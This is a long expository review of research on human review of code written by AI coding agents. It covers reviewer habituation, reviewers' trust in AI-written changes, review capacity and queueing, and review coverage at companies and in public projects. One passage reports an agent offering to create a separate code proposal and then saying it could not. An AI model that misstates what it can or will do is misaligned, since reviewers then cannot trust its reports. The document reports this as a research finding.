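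The laboratory figures are only a rough guide to code review, for several reasons. People in these experiments usually know what the target looks like, whereas a reviewer can look at a faulty line without understanding why it is wrong. If the Mozilla figures are even roughly right, ordinary bugs are not rare, so the comparison fits serious security faults better. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers tend to learn of a mistake weeks later or never, which may make the effect weaker for them. The smaller studies also reported more extreme results, a sign that journals may have favoured striking findings.

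### Over months of reviewing agents

Habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeated exposure to code changes that seemed fine, takes longer to develop than a laboratory session lasts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in popular public GitHub projects, those with at least 100 stars. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents, mainly Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025.

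Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into an early half and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the early halves to 36.8 percent in the late ones. Giving each reviewer equal weight produces almost the same result, 30.5 and 36.6 percent, so the increase did not come from a few very busy reviewers. Just over half of the reviewers approved a larger share of reviews in their late half, 28 percent approved a smaller share, and the rest did not change.

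The paper's headline figure is larger, a gain of 14.5 points. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, and approvals rose from 27.9 percent in the first group to 42.4 percent in the last. They don't make clear how they formed the groups. They may have divided each person's reviews into tenths, in which case every group contains the same people. But if they pooled all the reviews by number, so that everyone's fortieth review went together, the last group would contain nobody from the less active half of reviewers, who wrote 17 reviews or fewer. The increase could then partly reflect the change in reviewers between groups.

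The first five groups average 29.3 percent and the last five 36.7 percent. These averages are close to the figures for the halves, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rise of 6.7 points is the safer estimate because it compares each person with themselves.

A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes, or only comment. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 percent of reviews in the first group to 5.6 percent in the last. More than half of the reviews in both groups were comments without a verdict, so an approval rate of 30 or 40 percent does not mean that reviewers refused everything else.

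Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words fell by 28 percent. Comparing each person's early and late reviews showed that both declines were unlikely to be due to chance.

The median time between the opening of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That interval includes waiting time, so it can't be used to tell how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer and that reviewers spent less time inspecting them. The longer wait is plausible, but nobody measured inspection time.

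To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8 percent of human changes and 30.7 percent of agent changes. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents. It fell further in July, to 22.2 percent, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews.

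Reviewers therefore seem unlikely to have become more lenient in general, but this comparison is weaker than the one between early and late halves because it tracks groups by month rather than the same individuals. The work may also have changed. If developers started giving their easy jobs to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have become harder to approve. The typical size of agent changes stayed the same, but size does not reliably indicate difficulty.

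### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' changes because the changes got better. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. People who use an agent for months may also learn which jobs suit it and how to word instructions. Their agents' changes would then improve as they gained experience, while human changes would not, which would fit the pattern in the data.

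Yu and colleagues tried to rule out a general improvement in the agents by fitting a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers. Approval tended to track the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. But a person's review count always rises over time, and many reviewers had done too few reviews for a model to separate the two effects reliably. Such a model also can't distinguish a reviewer who has stopped looking at the code from one who has learned to give the agent better instructions.

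Yu and colleagues' main argument for habituation is that the more a reviewer's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall, with a correlation of -0.56. They argue that people with justified trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely. But the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers read the code. Comments would fall whether reviewers were habituated or justifiably trusting, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to write about, and approving a change generally takes less explanation than asking for another version.

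The results for individual agents are inconclusive overall. Approval of Copilot's changes rose by 9.1 points, clearly more than chance. Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and changed little for Codex and Cursor, but the uncertainty for all three was wide enough to include no effect.

The study establishes that people became more willing to approve agents' work, but not that more faults got through. Both explanations may be partly right. A reviewer who has seen fifty sound changes has good reason to spend less time on the next, and may therefore miss one that leaks customers' data.

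Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval trends alongside later defects. The last measure would provide some of the missing evidence. A reviewer who is rotated in may be less habituated but also knows less about the code.

A more direct test would be to plant known defects in a random sample of agent changes throughout the year, with a safeguard to stop them from being merged. If reviewers approved more changes but kept catching the same share of planted defects, their trust would look justified. If the share fell, habituation would be the better explanation. Outside reviewers could also grade early and late changes without knowing the dates, which would show whether the agents' code had improved.

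Fregnan and Baum both planted defects in code and tested people in a single session, so neither experiment can show what happens after months of reviewing an agent's code. Yu and colleagues used existing records, without planted defects.

Airports already use this method on working staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts fake images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Supervisors use the results to decide who needs retraining.

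Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets had increased them.

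Reviewers who expect planted defects are likely to look harder, so planting them would change the behaviour it is meant to measure. That is useful if the aim is to improve reviews, but to compare early and late reviews fairly, a team would have to plant defects at the same rate all year. The choice of defects also matters. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, the benefit was mainly in finding the letter that was planted more often. A reviewer who has practised on missing "break" statements might get better at finding those and still overlook an exposed card number.

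## Why AI-written changes are harder to judge

Even a rested reviewer with an empty queue has to decide how closely to read a change, and that decision used to depend heavily on who wrote it. Suppose a colleague who has maintained the ticket site's payment code for five years proposes ignoring repeat requests for one minute. The reviewer can assume the colleague has considered failed payments, and can ask why the limit is one minute and not five. If a coding agent writes the same lines and the person submitting them hasn't read them, the reviewer can't assume anyone has considered failed payments, and may have nobody to ask about the limit.

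### What reviewers knew about authors

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 78 percent had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. When judging a human-written change, 78 percent considered the author's track record and almost three quarters considered how well the author knew that part of the code. For AI-written changes, more than half considered the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, but only 44 percent considered that person's knowledge of the code. About a third considered the AI tool's reputation.

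Overall, 65 percent initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24 percent trusted both equally, and 11 percent trusted the AI-written changes more.

Reviewers can rely less on an agent's reputation than on a colleague's, because a developer who checks every line and one who checks nothing can use the same agent. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to read reliable colleagues' code less rigorously, but now need to check every change as closely as they would an intern's. An author's confidence may also be a less reliable sign of good code than before. In an older experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure.

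It is not obvious who counts as the author of an AI-written change. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public GitHub projects and found that 40 percent of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent. Agents' changes therefore receive independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

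### Reports from one large company

Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account of how reviewers experience these changes. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 people at a multinational software company. They recruited most interviewees for their heavy review loads, but drew the survey sample at random from people who had recently commented on code. Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their current reviews with their earlier ones.

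| Experience since AI-assisted coding began | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Changes were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews were less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewers felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Code repeated existing functions | 39% | 26% |
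| Reviewers felt more drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Changes lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes recurred | 24% | 32% |
| Descriptions lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The remaining respondents noticed no difference or gave a neutral answer. These are changes in frequency, so they do not mean that most authors now cannot explain their code. About a quarter of respondents met such an author at least half the time, while 47 percent encountered oversized changes that often.

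Reviewers reported that descriptions had improved but that authors were less able to explain their changes. Both are plausible, because an agent can write a fluent description of code its user has never read. Interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out why someone made the change. One interviewee suggested that AI may simply have led more changes to include descriptions and tests, which would explain why survey respondents complained less about missing context.

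Interviewees and survey respondents reported different experiences with repeated mistakes. Some interviewees felt that they kept correcting the same errors, and one had blocked a change only to receive a very similar one a month later. Survey respondents said they saw repeated mistakes less often than before, and that authors failed to address their comments less often. Both groups may be describing their own work accurately. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior people with more to review, and that some of them worked on old code where AI tools are less precise.

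The comparisons are less reliable than the total of 2,590 responses suggests. Only 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey also split respondents between sets of questions, so each comparison in the table is based on answers from 242 to 322 people. They compared the present with an earlier period from memory, and nobody checked their answers against the code. Chance could also explain the result for repeated functions more easily than most of the others. The results are good evidence that reviewing feels harder at this company, but weaker evidence about how many more faults get through.

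### Faults in tidy code

When a person rushes the logic, the code fairly often has confusing names and missing comments too, so the reviewer knows to slow down. A coding agent produces clear names, neat formatting and helpful comments whether or not the logic is right, so tidiness no longer helps a reviewer decide where to look.

A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written fix to an email product. The fix solved the reported problem but would have broken part of the way people almost always view mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. Comparing the change with the bug report would not have revealed the new fault, because a reviewer also needed to know how people normally use the product.

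Agarwal and colleagues used developers' public writing to build a theory of how such faults get past reviewers. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and had a language model label a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. They then worked out by hand how 26 factors, such as workload, reading depth and code quality, might affect one another.

One theory is that polished code makes reviewers read less closely and find fewer faults, while scepticism towards AI makes them read more closely and find more, but takes more time. Some of the developers quoted describe a different problem, in which the fault looks like correct code. Scepticism would help a reviewer who skims because the code looks professional, but it would be less help to one who already reads every line but doesn't know how people use the product.

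The theory is a set of proposals for others to test. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the sources overrepresent outspoken early adopters, include vendors' advocacy, and may include text written by AI. Support for a complaint also does not grow in proportion to the number of people who repeat it.

### Unclear intent and repeated functions

When an experienced colleague writes an odd line, a reviewer can reasonably suspect it has a purpose. But an agent may add a setting, a fallback or a whole feature that nobody requested, and the reviewer can't tell from the code whether someone wanted it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees often asks authors whether they meant to include these additions, and they often say they did not. If the reviewer doesn't ask, the team has to maintain code that serves no purpose.

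In the survey, 56 percent agreed that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15 percent disagreed. Respondents also agreed, by 44 to 20 percent, that authors discuss designs with them less in advance. Several interviewees explained that AI lets authors quickly build and try out a design. The reviewer then first sees the idea as finished code and has to judge both whether the team should build it and whether it works.

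Respondents were about evenly split on whether they now lacked the author's reasoning more or less often. Human authors often left out their reasons too, but the difference may be that a reviewer could usually get them by asking.

Duplicated functions are hard to spot because the change includes only the new copy, not the original. Suppose the ticket site already has a function that checks whether a payment card has expired, and an agent writes a second one. The new function may be correct, readable and well tested, so only a reviewer who knows about the original or searches for it will notice the duplicate. An interviewee who works in a repository of more than 22,000 projects doubted that an agent would find how another team had already solved a problem. Agents also copy patterns they find, including old ones that the team is trying to abandon.

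*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents introduce significantly more redundant code than people do, while reviewers express more neutral or positive emotions about agents' changes. The paper interprets this to mean that reviewers check that the code works but not whether it repeats existing code. That may be right, but the tone of a comment is weak evidence of what a reviewer noticed. Reviewers may notice the redundancy but find it less annoying from an agent than from a colleague, whom they expect to know better.

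If reviewers do miss duplication, review is becoming less effective at keeping code easy to maintain, its traditional strength. Rapid merging makes duplication harder to spot because reviewers struggle to keep up with what the shared code already contains.

### When the author asks the agent

Some authors pass a reviewer's questions to their agent, which leaves the reviewer directing work that has someone else's name on it. One interviewee described coaching an agent through its user, who relayed the comments but couldn't get the code right. Another often asked authors why they had done something and was told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way.

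Asking the agent directly can mislead a reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-turn conversation in which a reviewer asked for part of a change as a separate proposal. The agent offered to create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one. The reviewer eventually complained that it should have said so before offering.

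Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. When people reviewed agent-written code, their conversations had 11.8 percent more comments on average than when they reviewed human-written code. That is about a fifth of a comment more per conversation than the average of 1.76 for human-written code.

Even this small difference is hard to interpret. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and AI reviewers started many of the rest. The researchers identified the author by the account that submitted the change, so they counted AI-written code as human-written whenever a developer submitted it under their own name. Agents also tend to reply to comments, while a human author may fix the problem without replying, so some of the extra comments may be routine replies.

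When the study's categories are added up, about 43 percent of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code included a question, compared with 23 percent on agent-written code. Opening comments that gave only a suggestion, without a question or a criticism, made up 33 percent on agent-written code and 12 percent on human-written code. Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they doubt that an agent can give useful reasons, but some of them probably assigned the task themselves and already knew what the change was for.

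### Doing the author's thinking

If nobody can explain a change, reviewers have to work out for themselves why it should be correct. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve. For human-written changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour, chosen by 41 percent, but only 24 percent chose tests for AI-written changes. Instead, 55 percent said they needed to reason through all the critical cases themselves when the change was AI-written, compared with 28.5 percent when it was human-written.

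Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when reviewing AI-written changes, but less willing to approve the changes based on the results. This caution makes sense if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. For example, an agent that works from the wrong assumption that customers never need to retry a failed payment can write a test that expects the site to refuse a second attempt, and the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

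When respondents had a doubt about a change and no time to check it, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19 percent for a human-written change. Uncertainty about who was responsible for the code was also about twice as common a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, at 29 percent compared with 15 percent for human-written code.

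*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, when revisions had passed automated tests, respondents were also less willing to accept the AI-written ones without further explanation. The gap was largest for refactoring, where 146 people gave the AI version a lower rating and 21 a higher one. Refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so a reviewer has to be confident that it hasn't altered any behaviour the tests don't cover. The survey had 239 respondents, as did the one Rahman and colleagues used, so the two may be the same survey and should not count as separate confirmation.

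In both papers, respondents answered each question about human-written changes before answering it about AI-written ones, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference. They were also describing what they would do, not what they had done. Reviewers on GitHub approved a growing share of agents' changes over several months in 2025, which would be surprising if many reviewers refused to approve changes they were unsure about. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes merged without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. More people may now be reviewing agents' changes, with each reviewer becoming quicker to approve them.

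### Counts of defects in AI-written code

CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, reported in December 2025 that AI-written changes contained an average of 10.83 issues, compared with 6.45 in human-written ones. It examined 470 open-source changes on GitHub, of which 320 showed signs of AI involvement. It treated the other 150 as human-written, but some of them may have been AI-written without showing such signs. The company counted issues under its own classification, which ranges from logic errors to formatting, and these issues are not confirmed faults. The averages are also per change, so if the AI-written changes were longer, they could have had more issues even if each line was just as good.

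CodeRabbit benefits commercially if people believe AI-written code needs more review. Its ratio of about 1.7 may still be accurate, but teams should not use it to estimate how many more bugs they will have.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code written by people with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and it had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human-written code had more maintainability problems. The models tested are much weaker than today's coding agents, which can run and correct their own code, so the comparison may no longer hold.

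If the shift from maintainability problems to security vulnerabilities does hold, it would make review harder, because changes would contain fewer of the faults that reviewers often comment on and more of those they rarely mentioned in Bacchelli and Bird's study.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the studies it reviewed most often report functional errors and stability problems. This partly reflects what researchers choose to test, since it is much easier to show that a program gives the wrong answer than that it duplicates code elsewhere in a large project.

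### Experiments on finding the faults

To find out whether defects in AI-written code are harder to spot, researchers would need to give reviewers human-written and AI-written code with known defects and compare the share they catch in each. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with professional reviewers. The closest experiments keep the code the same and change what reviewers believe about its origin.

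In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People wrote all the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool, and the same part was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others. Participants spent up to 60 percent longer looking at labelled code, while the distance their eyes jumped between points, a rough measure of how thoroughly they read, stayed about the same. The label included a supposed prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, so they may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them.

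A larger experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), measured decisions by asking 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Some revisions were incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

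This result casts some doubt on the value of the caution that reviewers report in surveys, since simply knowing that AI wrote something may not make people better at rejecting mistakes. It does not show that AI-written code is as easy to judge as human-written code, because a label can't reproduce the mistakes an agent typically makes or the loss of a colleague who could have explained the change.

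*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of 917 programming students, comes closer to using AI's own code. The students received AI-generated code into which the researchers had inserted small bugs. About 90 percent of all sessions ended successfully, but that figure measures how often students solved the exercise, not how often they noticed an inserted bug. Students repairing their own exercises also have more reason to test the code than a reviewer with a queue of changes.

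Knowing the subject without knowing how to program does not seem to be enough to judge AI-written code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users judged AI-generated data analyses and did not consistently detect any of the flaws. Most missed that the AI had ignored seasonal variation when analysing peak sales, although seasons matter a great deal in marketing.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers wrote software with an AI assistant. In two sessions, the developer caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One read the code for updating user profiles and saw at once that anyone could edit another person's profile by changing the user number in the request. The other asked the AI about security concerns and learned that the code was vulnerable to attacks that overload a site. In the remaining 12, the developers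 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The developers were writing code rather than reviewing it, and each had different code, so two out of 14 is not a detection rate. But most could not have warned a reviewer about the vulnerabilities, because they had not noticed them.

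## When output exceeds review capacity

Suppose ten developers each spend eight hours a week reviewing code and read 300 lines an hour. The team's review capacity is then 24,000 lines a week. If they write 10,000 lines a week and each change needs one reviewer, reading everything takes 42 percent of that capacity.

Coding agents can quickly increase how much code a team writes. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the average change merged by a person at Meta contained 105.9 percent more significant lines than a year earlier, and that each developer produced 51 percent more changes a month. They attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes to agents. If the size and number of changes grew at the same rates in the team of ten, its output would rise to about 3.1 times its earlier level (2.059 × 1.51). The team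 would write 31,100 lines a week, which is 130 percent of what it can read.

To read all of that in the same hours, the reviewers would have to speed up from 300 to 389 lines an hour. At 300, they could leave 23 percent of the code unread, or each spend about ten and a half hours a week on review instead of eight. Otherwise the backlog would grow by 7,100 lines a week, reaching almost three weeks of review work after ten weeks.

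Hiring more developers who work like the others would not help. Each developer now writes 3,110 lines a week and can review 2,400, so an eleventh would add more to the queue than they removed. One person who did almost nothing but review could cover the shortfall in about 24 hours a week, but they would have to know all of the team's code and stay attentive throughout.

The example is only illustrative. Meta's two growth figures may cover different sets of changes, because the size figure counts only changes that people merged. If many of the additional changes were small edits that software merged automatically, multiplying the figures overstates the growth. The result also depends on how much of its review capacity a team already used and how fast it reads. A team that used less than 32 percent of its capacity before could triple its output and still read everything. At 200 lines an hour,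 the low end of the usual advice, the new output would take 194 percent of capacity, while at 500 it would take 78 percent.

Meta's reviewers seem to have fallen behind. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was dropping and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. They were presenting a system that approves low-risk changes automatically, so they had reason to stress the backlog.

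### Why waits grow before capacity is full

A team with spare capacity can still have a queue, because changes arrive irregularly. If three come in on Tuesday afternoon and none on Wednesday, the reviewer may have enough time for all three over the two days, but some will still have to wait.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, and the time each review takes varies randomly around an average, S. The share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up is the utilisation, u. The average time from submission to the end of the review, T, is then

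T = S / (1 − u)

A new change waits for the review of every change ahead of it and then for its own, and each review takes S on average. Changes arrive at a rate of u/S and stay for T on average, so an average of uT/S changes are ahead of a new one. Reviewing those takes uT, so T = uT + S, and solving for T gives the formula.

Suppose each of the ten developers has a separate queue, and every change is 300 lines long and takes an hour to review on average. As the team writes more changes of this size, the time each one takes grows as follows:

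| Lines written per week | Share of capacity used | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42% | 1.7 hours |
| 16,000 | 67% | 3 hours |
| 20,000 | 83% | 6 hours |
| 22,000 | 92% | 12 hours |
| 23,000 | 96% | 24 hours |
| 31,100 | 130% | grows every week |

Doubling output from 10,000 to 20,000 lines more than triples the average time, although a sixth of the capacity is still free. The times are in reviewing hours, so 12 hours takes a week and a half if a reviewer spends eight hours a week on reviews. If changes also become longer, S rises, and so does every time in the table.

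Teams can do better than the formula predicts by sharing reviews. At 90 percent of capacity, it gives an average of ten hours for a one-hour review. If any of the ten developers could take the next change from a common queue, the average would be only about 1.7 hours, because one of them would usually be free soon. But developers can share a queue only if they all know the code well enough to review it. If only one person understands the payment code, payment changes wait in a separate queue for that person.

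A fairly small increase in code can cause long review delays for a busy team. If output rises by 30 percent, a team using 70 percent of its review capacity moves to 91 percent, and the average review, including the wait, goes from 3.3 to 11 times as long as the reading.

The business software company Salesforce had an increase of about that size. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that changes there regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, and that reviews took longer every quarter. At 300 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes more than three hours to review, or two fifths of the reviewer's weekly review time in the example. Yet the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with these changes.

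That interpretation is reasonable, since a longer change should take longer to review. But Salesforce gives no figures for review times, and some of the largest changes may have consisted mostly of routine generated code that needed little attention. Salesforce was also introducing its own review tool, Prizm, which groups related edits so that reviewers do not have to read file by file. The measure is still useful, because a team can plot review time against change size to see whether people have stopped reading the longest changes properly, without needing defect records.

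### A company that tripled its output

The most detailed record of output outgrowing review comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged changes per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes.

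The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company's own labels attributed about 90 percent of changes to AI. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller changes to meet the target.

The capacity calculation can also be done with these records instead of Meta's figures. Average lines changed per developer rose from 5,246 a month to 12,505. At 300 lines an hour, the time needed to read one developer's output would have risen from about four hours a week to nearly ten. If every developer had eight hours a week for review, the company would have gone from needing half of its review capacity to needing 120 percent of it. Some of those lines were probably generated files or simple tests that nobody needs to read slowly, so the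 true figure may be lower.

The number of changes across the company grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing code. The multiple calculated from Meta's figures is also 3.1, but it is for lines of code rather than changes. The number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers, language models that comment on changes or approve them.

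| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent approval from a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on more changes in April 2026 than in early 2025, although the share they commented on fell. For every 100 changes the company produced in early 2025, it produced about 310 in April 2026. People commented on 39 of the 100 and did not review 11 at all. Of the 310, they commented on about 65 and did not review 99. The number of changes they commented on therefore rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

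Individual reviewers followed the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Almost all the additional reviews were silent approvals or were done by software. The doubling does not prove that people stopped looking at the code, since better code would also have given them less to comment on.

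Three commented reviews a month is few enough to suggest that reading time was not the only limit on the typical reviewer. Reviewers may have lacked the knowledge of the code, the energy or the motivation to do more, and a calculation in lines per hour leaves out all three.

### Queues that shorten when people stop reading

Waiting times at the company rose through 2025 and then appeared to recover in early 2026. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved edit to the merge, and found that the time within which nine out of ten changes were merged peaked at about 66 hours.

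The recovery did not extend to changes that a person reviewed with comments. For those, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the increase in output to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall waiting time fell because a smaller share of changes went through this slower process. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

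People did not treat AI-written changes more casually than others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to receive a human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge. They went through about as many review rounds, which suggests that reviewers had more to ask but did not send the code back more often. The comparison is weaker for the last months because few changes then lacked the AI label.

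The fall in human coverage was partly deliberate, so it should not count entirely as a failure. A company may sensibly decide that nobody needs to approve a corrected spelling in a help page. The coverage figures alone don't show whether the 99 changes that no person reviewed were harmless. The company had unusually generous AI budgets and a public target that rewarded merging, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

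### What the revert rate misses

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The share of the company's changes that were reverts fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no rise among developers who adopted AI. Reverts should have become more common if less human review had let many more serious faults through.

They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week, these developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than developers who had merged other changes. But they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than just doing more repairs.

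This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim. Several kinds of damage could still occur while the revert rate stays stable.

He and colleagues estimate that at the usage levels of April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. Reverts therefore made up a smaller share of changes, but the people who run the software still had more failures to deal with.

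Developers often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it, especially when other code depends on it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes overall. These fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. He et al. could not tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. AI tools also write more consistent titles for changes, which makes their bug fixes easier to recognise and may account for part of the increase.

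Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. Customers complain within the hour if a change to the ticket site doubles every charge, but months may pass before anyone finds out that a change lets strangers read other people's bookings. Reviewers notice some old faults while reading new code, so a company that reads less of its code may discover fewer of its mistakes. The steepest rise in AI-written changes came after November 2025, and the records end in April 2026, which leaves little time for hard-to-notice faults to appear in them.

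Reverts are an even worse measure of maintainability, long the main strength of review, because developers rarely revert a working change just because it duplicates an existing function. A better test would compare unread changes with similar changes that a person had read, counting the later repairs, incidents and hours of work in the files each change touched.

### Agents' changes in public projects

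Public projects also record who commented on each change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

| Recorded review | Agents' changes | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

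The first two rows add up to 28,246 changes with no recorded human review, or 84 percent of the total. The shares here are calculated from the counts because one percentage in the paper's text is wrong. The text gives 40.34 percent as the share of reviewed changes that both people and AI commented on, but 4,034 out of 12,975 is 31.09 percent. The wrong figure appears to be the count with a decimal point added.

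The 84 percent of agents' changes counted as unreviewed can include changes that someone read. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues counted silently approved changes as unreviewed because they could not distinguish them from changes that nobody opened. The counts are also of proposed changes, so some of the unreviewed ones may never have been merged.

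Their figures are therefore most comparable to the share of commented human reviews at the company He and colleagues studied. That share was about 21 percent by the end, compared with 16 percent in the public projects. The company's 68 percent includes silent approvals and has no equivalent in the public-project data.

The low figure also depends heavily on the projects. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' changes with human-written ones, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' changes and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves 23,980 agents' changes, of which people took part in reviewing only about 10 percent. Many of the unreviewed changes may therefore come from projects in which one person directs an agent and has no colleagues to ask for a review. This matters little for a private experiment,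 but projects with 100 stars may have users who assume that somebody checks the code.

Even where people took part equally often in agents' and human-written changes, they made different kinds of comments. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. A person can tell an agent to repair a test without having judged the code, so counting every comment as a review exaggerates human scrutiny of agents' work. The remaining comments include remarks as brief as "thanks" or "looks good to me", because Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate these from real criticism.

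Agarwal and colleagues found that, by early 2026, the share of agents' merged changes that had no human review had fallen to about 14 percent. That finding and Duma and colleagues' results can both be right, because Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes and described a falling trend, whereas Duma and colleagues pooled all proposed changes in a dataset first described in 2025. Together, the results show how much a coverage figure depends on what counts as a review.

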